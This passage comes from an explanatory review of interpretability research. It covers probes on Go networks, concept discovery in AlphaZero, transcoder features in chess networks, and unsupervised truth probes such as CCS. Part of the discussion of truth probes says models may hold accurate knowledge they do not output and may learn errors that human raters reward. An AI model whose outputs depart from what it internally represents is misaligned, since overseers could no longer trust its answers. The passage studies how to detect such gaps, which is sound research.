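| "fuseki" (opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "wall" | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "eye" (surrounded empty space) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "cut" | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "sente" | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| "up" | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. The networks therefore contain some information about when commentators use these terms.

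Walls, eyes and cuts appear in both sets of labels. Probes on the same networks predicted the patterns very well but the corresponding words rather poorly, so for these concepts, a low score on the comment labels doesn't mean that the network lacks the information. The rules may not match the players' own definitions exactly, but the researchers attribute most of the gap to noise in the comments.

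Some of this noise comes from words with more than one meaning. "Me" is another word for an eye in Go, but in English it is usually a pronoun. Comments also mention things that aren't on the board. In one of the researchers' examples, a reviewer recommends a more solid move for White, "leaving no weaknesses or sente moves for black". A keyword search labels this position as positive for sente.

High scores can be misleading too. "Fuseki" means the opening, so a probe could predict it fairly well by counting how few stones are on the board. The control word "opponents" had an AUROC of 0.89 on ELF OpenGo, higher than 29 of the 30 Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues think such words are predictable because they correlate with certain Go concepts. A Go term could also be predictable because it correlates with some other concept.

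The two networks' scores were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 across words, even though the networks differ in training, design and strength. Both networks may represent the same concepts equally well, or the scores may depend mainly on how consistently reviewers use each word rather than on either network.

The board patterns were easiest to predict from early layers, and the comment terms mostly from the middle to late layers. The result for comment terms is the opposite of the decline that Lomasov and colleagues found in chess, so human concepts do not always become harder to predict as a network gets deeper. Tomlin and colleagues take this result as a sign that comments describe high-level patterns that are hard to capture with rules. Another possibility is that later layers contain more information about which features matter for the next move, and reviewers write about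 those features.

### When silence counts as absence

Reviewers often don't mention common structures such as eyes because they and the players already know about them, and the keyword search then labels these structures as absent. The effect on a probe's score depends on how common the concept is and how the score is calculated.

Suppose that a concept is present in 20% of positions, that reviewers mention it in a tenth of those, and that they never mention it when it is absent. Out of 1,000 positions:

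| | Comment mentions it | Comment doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 20 | 180 |
| Concept absent | 0 | 800 |

A perfect detector gives a score of 1 to the 200 positions with the concept and 0 to the other 800. Precision is the share of flagged positions that have a positive label, so here it is 20/200 = 0.10. Anyone who trusted the labels would conclude that the detector is wrong about nine in ten of the positions it flags.

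AUROC is more forgiving. All 20 positive examples score 1. Of the 980 negative examples, 800 score 0 and 180 score 1. A positive example therefore beats 800 of the negatives and ties with 180, and each tie counts as half:

AUROC = (800 + 180/2) / 980 ≈ 0.91

More generally, if the concept is present in a share p of positions and reviewers mention it in a share q of those, a perfect detector has

AUROC = 1 − ½ × p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

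A perfect detector's AUROC falls as the concept becomes more common. With q still at a tenth, it would be about 0.70 for a concept present in 63% of positions, which is the average Tomlin and colleagues found for comment terms on ELF OpenGo. If every position contained the concept, the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. So commentators' failure to mention a structure could alone explain a low score if the structure is on the board most of the time, but not if it is rare.

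For rare concepts, false mentions do more damage than missing ones. If reviewers of the 1,000 positions also use the word in 8 of the 800 positions without the concept, perhaps to say that there is no sente, the number of positive labels rises to 28, and the perfect detector gives 8 of them a score of 0. Its AUROC drops from 0.91 to 0.76, which is a larger drop than the 180 silent positions cause.

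The calculation assumes that reviewers choose at random which cases to mention. In practice, they are more likely to mention an atari that the player overlooked than an obvious one. A probe could learn to predict which cases reviewers mention, and rank the 20 mentioned positions above the 180 others. Its AUROC could then approach 1 and exceed the perfect detector's, so comparing AUROC scores would favour the wrong probe. To find out whether a probe has learned the concept or the reviewers' habit, researchers could sample positions whose comments don't contain the term and ask experts whether the concept is present.

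## Concepts taken from the model and named afterwards

If AlphaZero has learned ideas by playing itself that players have no word for, reviewers can't comment on them, nobody can write a formula for them, and a probe trained on human labels will miss them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separate the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They tried to teach the results to four grandmasters, and only then described them in words. The search needs no human labels, but people still have to judge what each direction means.

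### Finding a vector from AlphaZero's choices

The study defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. A concept counts as knowledge if it helps a person or another network solve a task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. Each concept is a weight vector v, as in a linear probe.

The examples come from AlphaZero's search, as they did for the Strategic Test Suite. Schut and colleagues pair the line it chose with one it rejected and look for the v that makes

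|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

as small as possible, on condition that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, respectively, and T is 5 or 10. The researchers enforce the "unit" part of their definition by keeping the sum small, which pushes most weights to zero. They add the same condition for rejected lines that branch off later, to exclude more of the vectors that fit by accident.

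As printed, the problem has the same flaw as Lomasov and colleagues' formula, because a vector of zeros solves it. The researchers must have added a constraint, such as requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and that the chosen line changes them by (2, 1, 0) relative to the rejected line after the first move and by (−1, 1, 1) after the second. The first number alone fails to meet that margin after the second move, and the third alone fails to meet it after the first. The second number is higher by 1 both times, so the solution is v = (0, 1, 0).

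Schut and colleagues distinguish two reasons for choosing a line. In active planning, the chosen line increases something, such as the activity of the pieces. In preventive planning, which chess players call prophylactic, it avoids increasing something, such as the risk of losing a piece. For preventive plans, the researchers reverse the inequality. The two problems are mathematically equivalent, because v solves the first exactly when −v solves the second, and v and −v have the same sum of absolute weights. Negating a vector for "more active pieces" in the first problem gives a vector for "fewer passive pieces" in the second. The person describing the vector therefore chooses whether to say that AlphaZero's line increases one thing or avoids increasing its opposite.

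A third possibility is that the two lines are about equally good and AlphaZero picked one arbitrarily. To exclude these cases, Schut and colleagues required the rejected line to have a clearly lower value, clearly fewer visits during the search, or both. They also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they simulated 1,308 games and kept the 3,974 positions where the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves, according to their 2023 preprint.

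### What the method assumes

The method can find only concepts that a weighted sum can read, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss others. Its preference for few non-zero weights is a further assumption. A single position gives at most a few dozen conditions, while layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, so some vector will almost always satisfy them. The solution never needs more non-zero weights than there are conditions, so if AlphaZero spread a concept evenly over a thousand numbers, the solution would use only a few of them.

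The method also treats each choice as having one explanation. Suppose the chosen line first makes the pieces more mobile and then makes the king safer, and the network stores mobility and king safety as separate numbers. The differences between the lines are then (1, 0) at the first step and (0, 1) at the second. The solution is v = (1, 1), so the method returns the sum of mobility and king safety as a single concept. Schut and colleagues mention that a plan may involve several concepts and leave that case to future work.

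Finally, the concept is supposed to be present in whichever line AlphaZero prefers. AlphaZero's choices therefore determine the labels, and those choices depend on what it was trained to do. The preprint includes a position where AlphaZero, playing Black, pushed a pawn and forced a draw. One grandmaster objected that every reasonable move led to a draw with perfect play, and that this one was the worst in practice because it gave White no chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to distinguish an easy draw from a difficult one. A vector taken from such a choice might reflect an arbitrary preference among equal moves.

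### Concepts that another network can learn

Many vectors found this way describe familiar ideas or fit only the position they came from. The first filter tests whether a concept helps another network play. For each vector v, the researchers collect prototypes, which are other positions where v also scores AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets, then train a student, an earlier copy of AlphaZero, to match the final network's move probabilities on the training set. Finally, they measure how often the two networks choose the same best move on the test set.

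The student shouldn't already know the concept, so Schut and colleagues chose the latest copy that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They report that this step removed 97.6% of the concepts. A copy from the very start of training would agree with AlphaZero on few moves and should always qualify, so it isn't obvious how this step could remove a concept. Presumably they considered only copies that already played reasonable chess, because they wanted a student that understood the game.

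For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, these students reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

However, students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so part of the benefit must come from the prototypes being good training material in general. An experiment in the preprint gives better evidence that the students learned something specific. Schut and colleagues trained students on one concept, tested them on others, and subtracted the improvement of a student trained on random data. The students gained significantly more on concepts that tended to occur in the same positions as the one they had studied.

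Even this doesn't test the vector directly, because the student is trained only on positions and AlphaZero's move probabilities. The student's improvement shows that the prototypes share something useful. To test whether v captures what they share, a researcher could add v to the student's activations without any training and check whether its moves improve on those positions in particular.

### Concepts missing from human games

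The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which is in the part of the network that outputs moves, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. They searched for new concepts in these two layers.

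For each concept, they tried to rebuild v from the k main directions of each set, and defined

novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.6, 0), and the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

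The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which may give them an advantage in this comparison. A researcher could measure any advantage by finding vectors the same way from positions in grandmasters' games and checking how many also count as novel.

A positive score shows only that AlphaZero's activations vary less along the relevant directions when the network processes human games. Grandmasters may not know the idea, or they may know it and avoid the positions where it would be useful.

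### Could the vector just mean "good position"?

The results on the Strategic Test Suite left open whether a vector could satisfy the conditions by measuring only how good a position is. Whether such a value vector satisfies them depends on whose turn it is because, according to the preprint, AlphaZero's activations switch between the two players' points of view with every move. For example, if the chosen line is worth 0.5 to the player who started it and the rejected line is worth 0.2, a value vector gives 0.5 and 0.2 when that player is to move, and the condition holds. When the opponent is to move, it gives −0.5 and −0.2, and the condition fails.

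For concepts that concern one player, Schut and colleagues used every second step, so a value vector could satisfy all the conditions. For concepts that concern both players, they used every step, and a value vector would fail about half the conditions. The printed formula for their vectors on the Strategic Test Suite also uses every step. If they applied it as printed, a pure value vector can't explain the 92% success rate there, although a vector that mixed value with something else might.

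The teaching filter might reject a value vector for one player. Nearly every position with a clearly better line would be a prototype of it, so a student trained on its prototypes should gain little more than one trained on random positions. The novelty filter might also reject it, because human games and AlphaZero's games both contain good and bad positions and should be about equally useful for rebuilding the vector. But neither filter was designed to detect value, and a vector that combined value with some feature typical of AlphaZero's games could pass both.

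Many of the vectors seem to have overlapped. Before comparing concepts with each other, the researchers dropped 580 of the 1,371 because their scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those of another concept. Some of these may be harmless duplicates, such as variants of the same Stockfish term. But the method would also produce many near-duplicates if it kept finding the same general quality in different positions.

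A direct test would be to find the direction in layer 19 along which the network's value rises fastest and apply both filters to it. Another test would be to remove that direction from every concept vector and check whether the remainder still satisfies the conditions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint's acknowledgements name the four participants: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The preprint doesn't identify which player got which score. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test, and most of the concepts differed between players.

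In the first phase, the grandmasters had two hours to find the best move in each position and write down their thoughts. In the second phase, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions. In the third phase, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. They worked at home, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed that the reasoning was wrong.

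| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero.

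That standard error can't be right. The gains add up to 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, with eight increases, three ties and two decreases. The gains vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one. Even then, the standard error is about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still significant by the usual test, which treats the 13 concepts as independent although they come from only four people. The directions of the changes alone are weaker evidence. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

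The study also had no control group. After an hour with AlphaZero's analysis, a grandmaster might look harder for quiet or surprising moves in any position. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for unusual ideas. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that some players wrote down AlphaZero's move but then chose another. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

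Because the players studied different concepts, half of each player's puzzles in the third phase could easily have been drawn from concepts that player hadn't studied, as a control. Players who had learned particular concepts would have improved mainly on puzzles for the concepts they studied, whereas players who had learned to expect AlphaZero's kind of move would have improved on both sets of puzzles.

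### Describing what the grandmasters learned

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles on a concept that Schut and colleagues discuss in detail. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king.

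The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. This description would fit many strong moves by grandmasters. The researchers admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples share, and that their descriptions may not capture the whole concept. Another player could test the description by reading it and then trying to tell the concept's prototypes from other positions in AlphaZero's games. If that player did no better than chance, the description would not have captured what the prototypes share.

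To connect the new concepts with known ones, Schut and colleagues calculated how strongly each concept's score predicted the others and drew a link wherever the relationship was statistically significant. They found links for 29% of all possible pairs, so a link alone is weak evidence of what a concept means. They concentrated on the strongest links.

The concept in these puzzles had a positive link to White's space in one direction and a negative link in the other. The researchers take the positive link as a sign that the plan gains space, and explain the negative one by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. Both explanations are plausible, but if opposite signs can support the same description, the links don't test it. It would be stricter to predict the signs before calculating them.

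### Patterns that nobody asked for

McGrath and colleagues had already faced the problem of naming when they looked for patterns in AlphaZero with non-negative matrix factorisation. AlphaZero's activations contain 256 numbers for each square of the board, none of them negative. The method approximates the numbers for every square by adding up a fixed set of patterns:

numbers for one square ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_K f_K

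The patterns f are the same for all squares and positions, but the amounts a vary. For example, with the patterns (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), a square with the numbers (2, 3, 7) contains 2 of the first and 3 of the second. Neither the amounts nor the patterns can be negative, so one pattern can't cancel another. This tends to produce patterns that resemble separate parts of the activation.

The researchers coloured each square by the amount of a pattern it contained and looked for a chess explanation. One pattern seemed to follow diagonal moves. The calculation used no labels, but a person had to choose K, the number of patterns, and the calculation doesn't indicate what any pattern means. With a larger K, a pattern for diagonal moves might split into separate patterns for bishops and queens. We can't tell mathematically which version is closer to the network's own categories, because a larger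 K always allows an approximation at least as good.

Newer methods use a much longer list of patterns and allow only a few of them to be active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild an activation from a few items on such a list, which researchers call features. A transcoder works in a similar way but imitates a step of the computation. It takes the input of a layer and tries to produce the layer's output:

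f = the K largest entries of W_E x + b_E, with all others set to zero

output ≈ W_D f + b_D

Here x is the input, f gives the activation of each feature, and training adjusts W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D. The columns of W_D are the directions that the features add to the output.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied transcoders to a Leela Chess Zero network. They analyzed its attention heads with a related method that also shows which square the information came from.

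Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, then scored samples of features from 1 to 5. The transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency, or how alike the squares were where a feature was active. Features from attention averaged 3.73, and the network's individual neurons 2.05. Both kinds of feature scored much lower for complexity, at 2.25 and 2.54.

The new features make more sense to people than neurons do, but the raters considered most of them fairly simple. If a feature stood for an idea unknown to human players, its squares might look unrelated to raters, who would then give it a low score for consistency. Choosing features by these ratings would therefore discard the concepts that Schut and colleagues were looking for.

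### Turning names into rules

Lin and colleagues also tested some of the names. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, suggested a meaning, and wrote a rule that a program could check. The table gives the precision, which is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and the recall, which is the share of the squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active.

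| Name of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Square the chosen move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square the chosen move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Mate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Position worth more than 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
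| Position worth less than −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

A feature's precision for a rule has to be compared with how often the rule holds anyway. Half of all squares are the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would have 50% precision for that rule. Mate threats are rare, so 67% precision for them is well above chance.

Low recall is a different problem. The feature for starting squares is active on only about one in 59 of them. Its name correctly describes the squares where it is active, but applies equally well to the rest. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network often draws finer distinctions than their rules do. If so, the network's category is narrower than the named one and doesn't have a name yet.

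The last two rows are relevant to the earlier question about value vectors. A late layer of this network has directions that are active mainly when the position as a whole is very good or very bad. AlphaZero's network has a different design, so this doesn't prove that AlphaZero has such directions, but it makes it more plausible that a method based on AlphaZero's preferences could pick one up.

### Predicting the effect of a feature

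A correct name should also predict what happens when a researcher changes the feature. In one position studied by Lin and colleagues, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers took a feature they had named "opponent's rook coverage" and copied its activation from a square that Black's rook defended onto h7. The probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated h7 as defended.

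The result was even clearer for the feature named "own pawn". Removing White's pawn on g2 from the board raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there but switching off the feature on g2 raised it to 90.6%. The two changes had almost the same effect, which is good evidence that the name is accurate.

Lin and colleagues also say the pawn matters because the network overvalues defence and falls into "strategic complacency". The evidence for this is weaker. Switching off the pawn feature also weakened a feature for queen exchanges, which the researchers connect with whether White's queen is protected. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature alone raised the checkmate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 points for the pawn feature. Copying a feature for rook threats onto another square lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2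 points. Several small effects may combine into a large one, but these experiments don't show that they do. "Complacency" is also an interpretation of the network's whole decision, so researchers can't test it by removing a piece from the board, as they can with "own pawn".

### Names in a network trained on human moves

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3, a network that predicts which move a human player will make. They found many features for familiar tactics, such as forks, where one piece attacks two others, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. Some features were hard to interpret from a list of positions but became clear once the researchers saw the squares where they were active.

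Researchers can easily make features look meaningful by showing only the best ones. Monroe and colleagues avoided this by annotating the first 20 features of each transcoder layer, whose order is arbitrary. But they wrote the annotations themselves, from the positions where each feature was most active. A feature could be active on forks in its 20 strongest examples and on something else in thousands of weaker ones. The precision test on Leela also includes weaker activations, sampling up to 1,000 per feature from those that reach at least a tenth of the feature's maximum.

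Features that match human chess terms are also less surprising in Maia-3 than in AlphaZero. People who know about forks look for them, so representing forks should help a network predict people's moves. Finding the same feature in AlphaZero would be stronger evidence that forks matter to good play and not just to human players.

Rules work well as tests for names like "fork" and "own pawn" because anyone can look at the board and check whether the name applies. To test the name "king safety" this way, a researcher would first have to write a formula for king safety, and the test would have the same limits as a probe trained on that formula.

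## Truth in language models, sought without labels

Some statements are easier to label as true or false than positions are to label for king safety, since anyone with an atlas can check that Paris is in France. But a truth probe would be most useful for statements that people can't check reliably, and human labels for those may be wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their probes answered yes-no questions fairly well. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the same rule.

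### When a model may know more than its labellers

Language models learn by imitating human text, so they can learn to repeat common misconceptions. Further training on human ratings can reward errors that the raters don't notice. In both cases, the model's activations may contain better information than its output. As shorthand, researchers say that the model "knows" this information.

Human labels are a poor way to find truth in a language model. As with the Go comments, a test on held-out labels would favour a probe that predicts the labellers' judgements, including their mistakes, over one that reports the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from limited evidence. Christiano and others drew this contrast in 2021.

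Burns hoped to avoid this problem. In the post *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, he argued that methods without labels scale better than methods with them, and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts by writing out each question with both answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, x⁺ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and x⁻ ("Are cats mammals? No"). Exactly one is true, but the probe gets no label showing which. Schut and colleagues took their contrasts from AlphaZero's search, whereas in CCS the researchers write both texts themselves.

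Burns and colleagues then record the activation at the end of each text and normalise it. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Ideally, the main remaining difference is that one text is true and the other false.

They then train a linear probe p, whose output is between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all pairs of

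(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

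To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which counts as "yes" because it is above 0.5.

The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also suggest a way to choose without labels, using statements of the form "A and B". If half of all statements are true and A and B are unrelated, "A and B" is true only a quarter of the time, so whichever output most of these statements get, high or low, should mean "false". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised.

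### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten question sets, including ones on the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of these sets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Accuracy varied about half as much across prompt wordings with CCS as with direct questions.

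The probes often worked on tasks they weren't trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the question sets, so it must have learned more than which of two particular answers was more common.

In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. When they asked one model, UnifiedQA, directly, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model still seemed to encode correct answers that it no longer gave. But most of the other models weren't misled, and the researchers saw similar behaviour when the earlier answers were correct, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen simply because the prompt was unusual.

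They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the logical consistency rule and finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair, PCA reached 70.1%, only about one point less than CCS. So most of the success seems to come from the pairs and the normalisation, and little from the consistency rule that was meant to identify truth.

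### The zero-loss argument

Farquhar and colleagues explain why the rule contributes so little. Let h be any feature of a question that is either 1 or 0, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The first term is zero because 1 − (1 − h) is h. The second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question mentions an animal. Each cell gives p(x⁺) and p(x⁻).

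| Question | Correct answer | Probe for truth | Probe for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | no | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of exactly zero on all four questions, although the animal probe gets two of them wrong.

Trained probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result. They made the second term of the loss symmetrical, so that it rewards outputs near 1 as well as near 0. Reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions then leaves its loss unchanged. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, and the most confident output is still 0.1 away from 0 or 1.

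These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear for every feature or that training would find them. The animal probe has to output 1 when the question mentions an animal and the answer is "Yes", and when it mentions no animal and the answer is "No". As with the colour of a disc in Othello, a linear probe can do this only if the network has already computed whether the two match. Truth has the same form, since a text is true when the answer it gives matches the correct one. That comparison is obviously useful to a language model, but experiments have to test whether the model also makes less useful ones, such as the animal one.

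### Distracting words and a stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS and PCA could classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, both did well on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did so perfectly.

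In a more natural version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the network did contain information about the reviews' sentiment, but the unsupervised methods did not find it.

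Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice or both words appeared once, rather than Alice's opinion itself. The prompt also makes Alice unusually important, because a text in which everyone copies her is likely to continue with her answer. The experiment is good evidence that the method finds whatever is most prominent, but it doesn't show that the method would fail on ordinary questions without such a distraction.

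The third experiment replaced Alice's explicit opinion with an explanation that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies and gave correct answers on other topics. PCA remained accurate. A model with extra training in following instructions was harder to distract, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes reliably matched it.

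### Additional constraints and better prompts

Burns expected only a few features to behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent.

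The same problem limits attempts to add further rules. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) cites a variant called VINC-S, which requires a probe to give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. That should exclude some probes that track accidents of wording. But Alice's opinion stays the same however the question is phrased, so a probe for her opinion would also meet this requirement.

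*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for consistent labels instead of a direction in the activations. In one version, the model labels every example and a program removes contradictions. The researchers then train the model on some of the labelled examples, have it relabel the rest, and repeat. The final labels should be logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. On small training sets, these labels have worked as well as correct ones. But *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods are semi-supervised, because they start from a model that has already learned from human text. If that text contains a consistent misconception, the labels can be consistent but wrong.

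Better prompts can help as well. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The unsupervised methods did better when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths. But the researchers needed the correct answers to see this, and without them they would have had no principled way to choose between the prompts.

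*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these methods on harder data. In one experiment, the methods had to recognise correct solutions to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

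They also used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the answers of nearly every method matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. The exception was a method that combined many directions found by PCA, but it was not reliable on the other tasks.

### Training on easy statements

Another approach is to train a truth probe on easy statements, which people can label reliably, and apply it to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on comparisons between numbers and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it achieved an AUROC of 0.87, better than any unsupervised method they trained on mostly safe commands. On an 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.67.

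This approach depends on how well a truth direction transfers, and the early results were mixed. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one kind of truth probe failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark later reported linear truth directions that did transfer between topics and sentence structures. Garg compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. On most of the datasets, wording alone barely predicted truth, so the probes must have used other information.

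Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements looks worse. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, as it would if it had learned that a large first number means "true". Marks and Tegmark's probe was right 7% of the time on a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% on one with 70 billion. The probe on the smaller model may have learned something similar to the classifier.

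*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives some of its results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (layers 4–10) | "Paris is not in Australia" | about 0 |
| One-step arithmetic (layer 25) | City facts, negations and pairs of facts | 0.96 on average |
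| Counting over two cities (layer 25) | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Two-step arithmetic (layer 25) | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranked every false statement above every true one. This would happen if the early layers represented only whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth for "Paris is in France" but is the opposite of truth for a sentence with "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore think an earlier study that described truth as two-dimensional captured a transitional stage in the model's processing.

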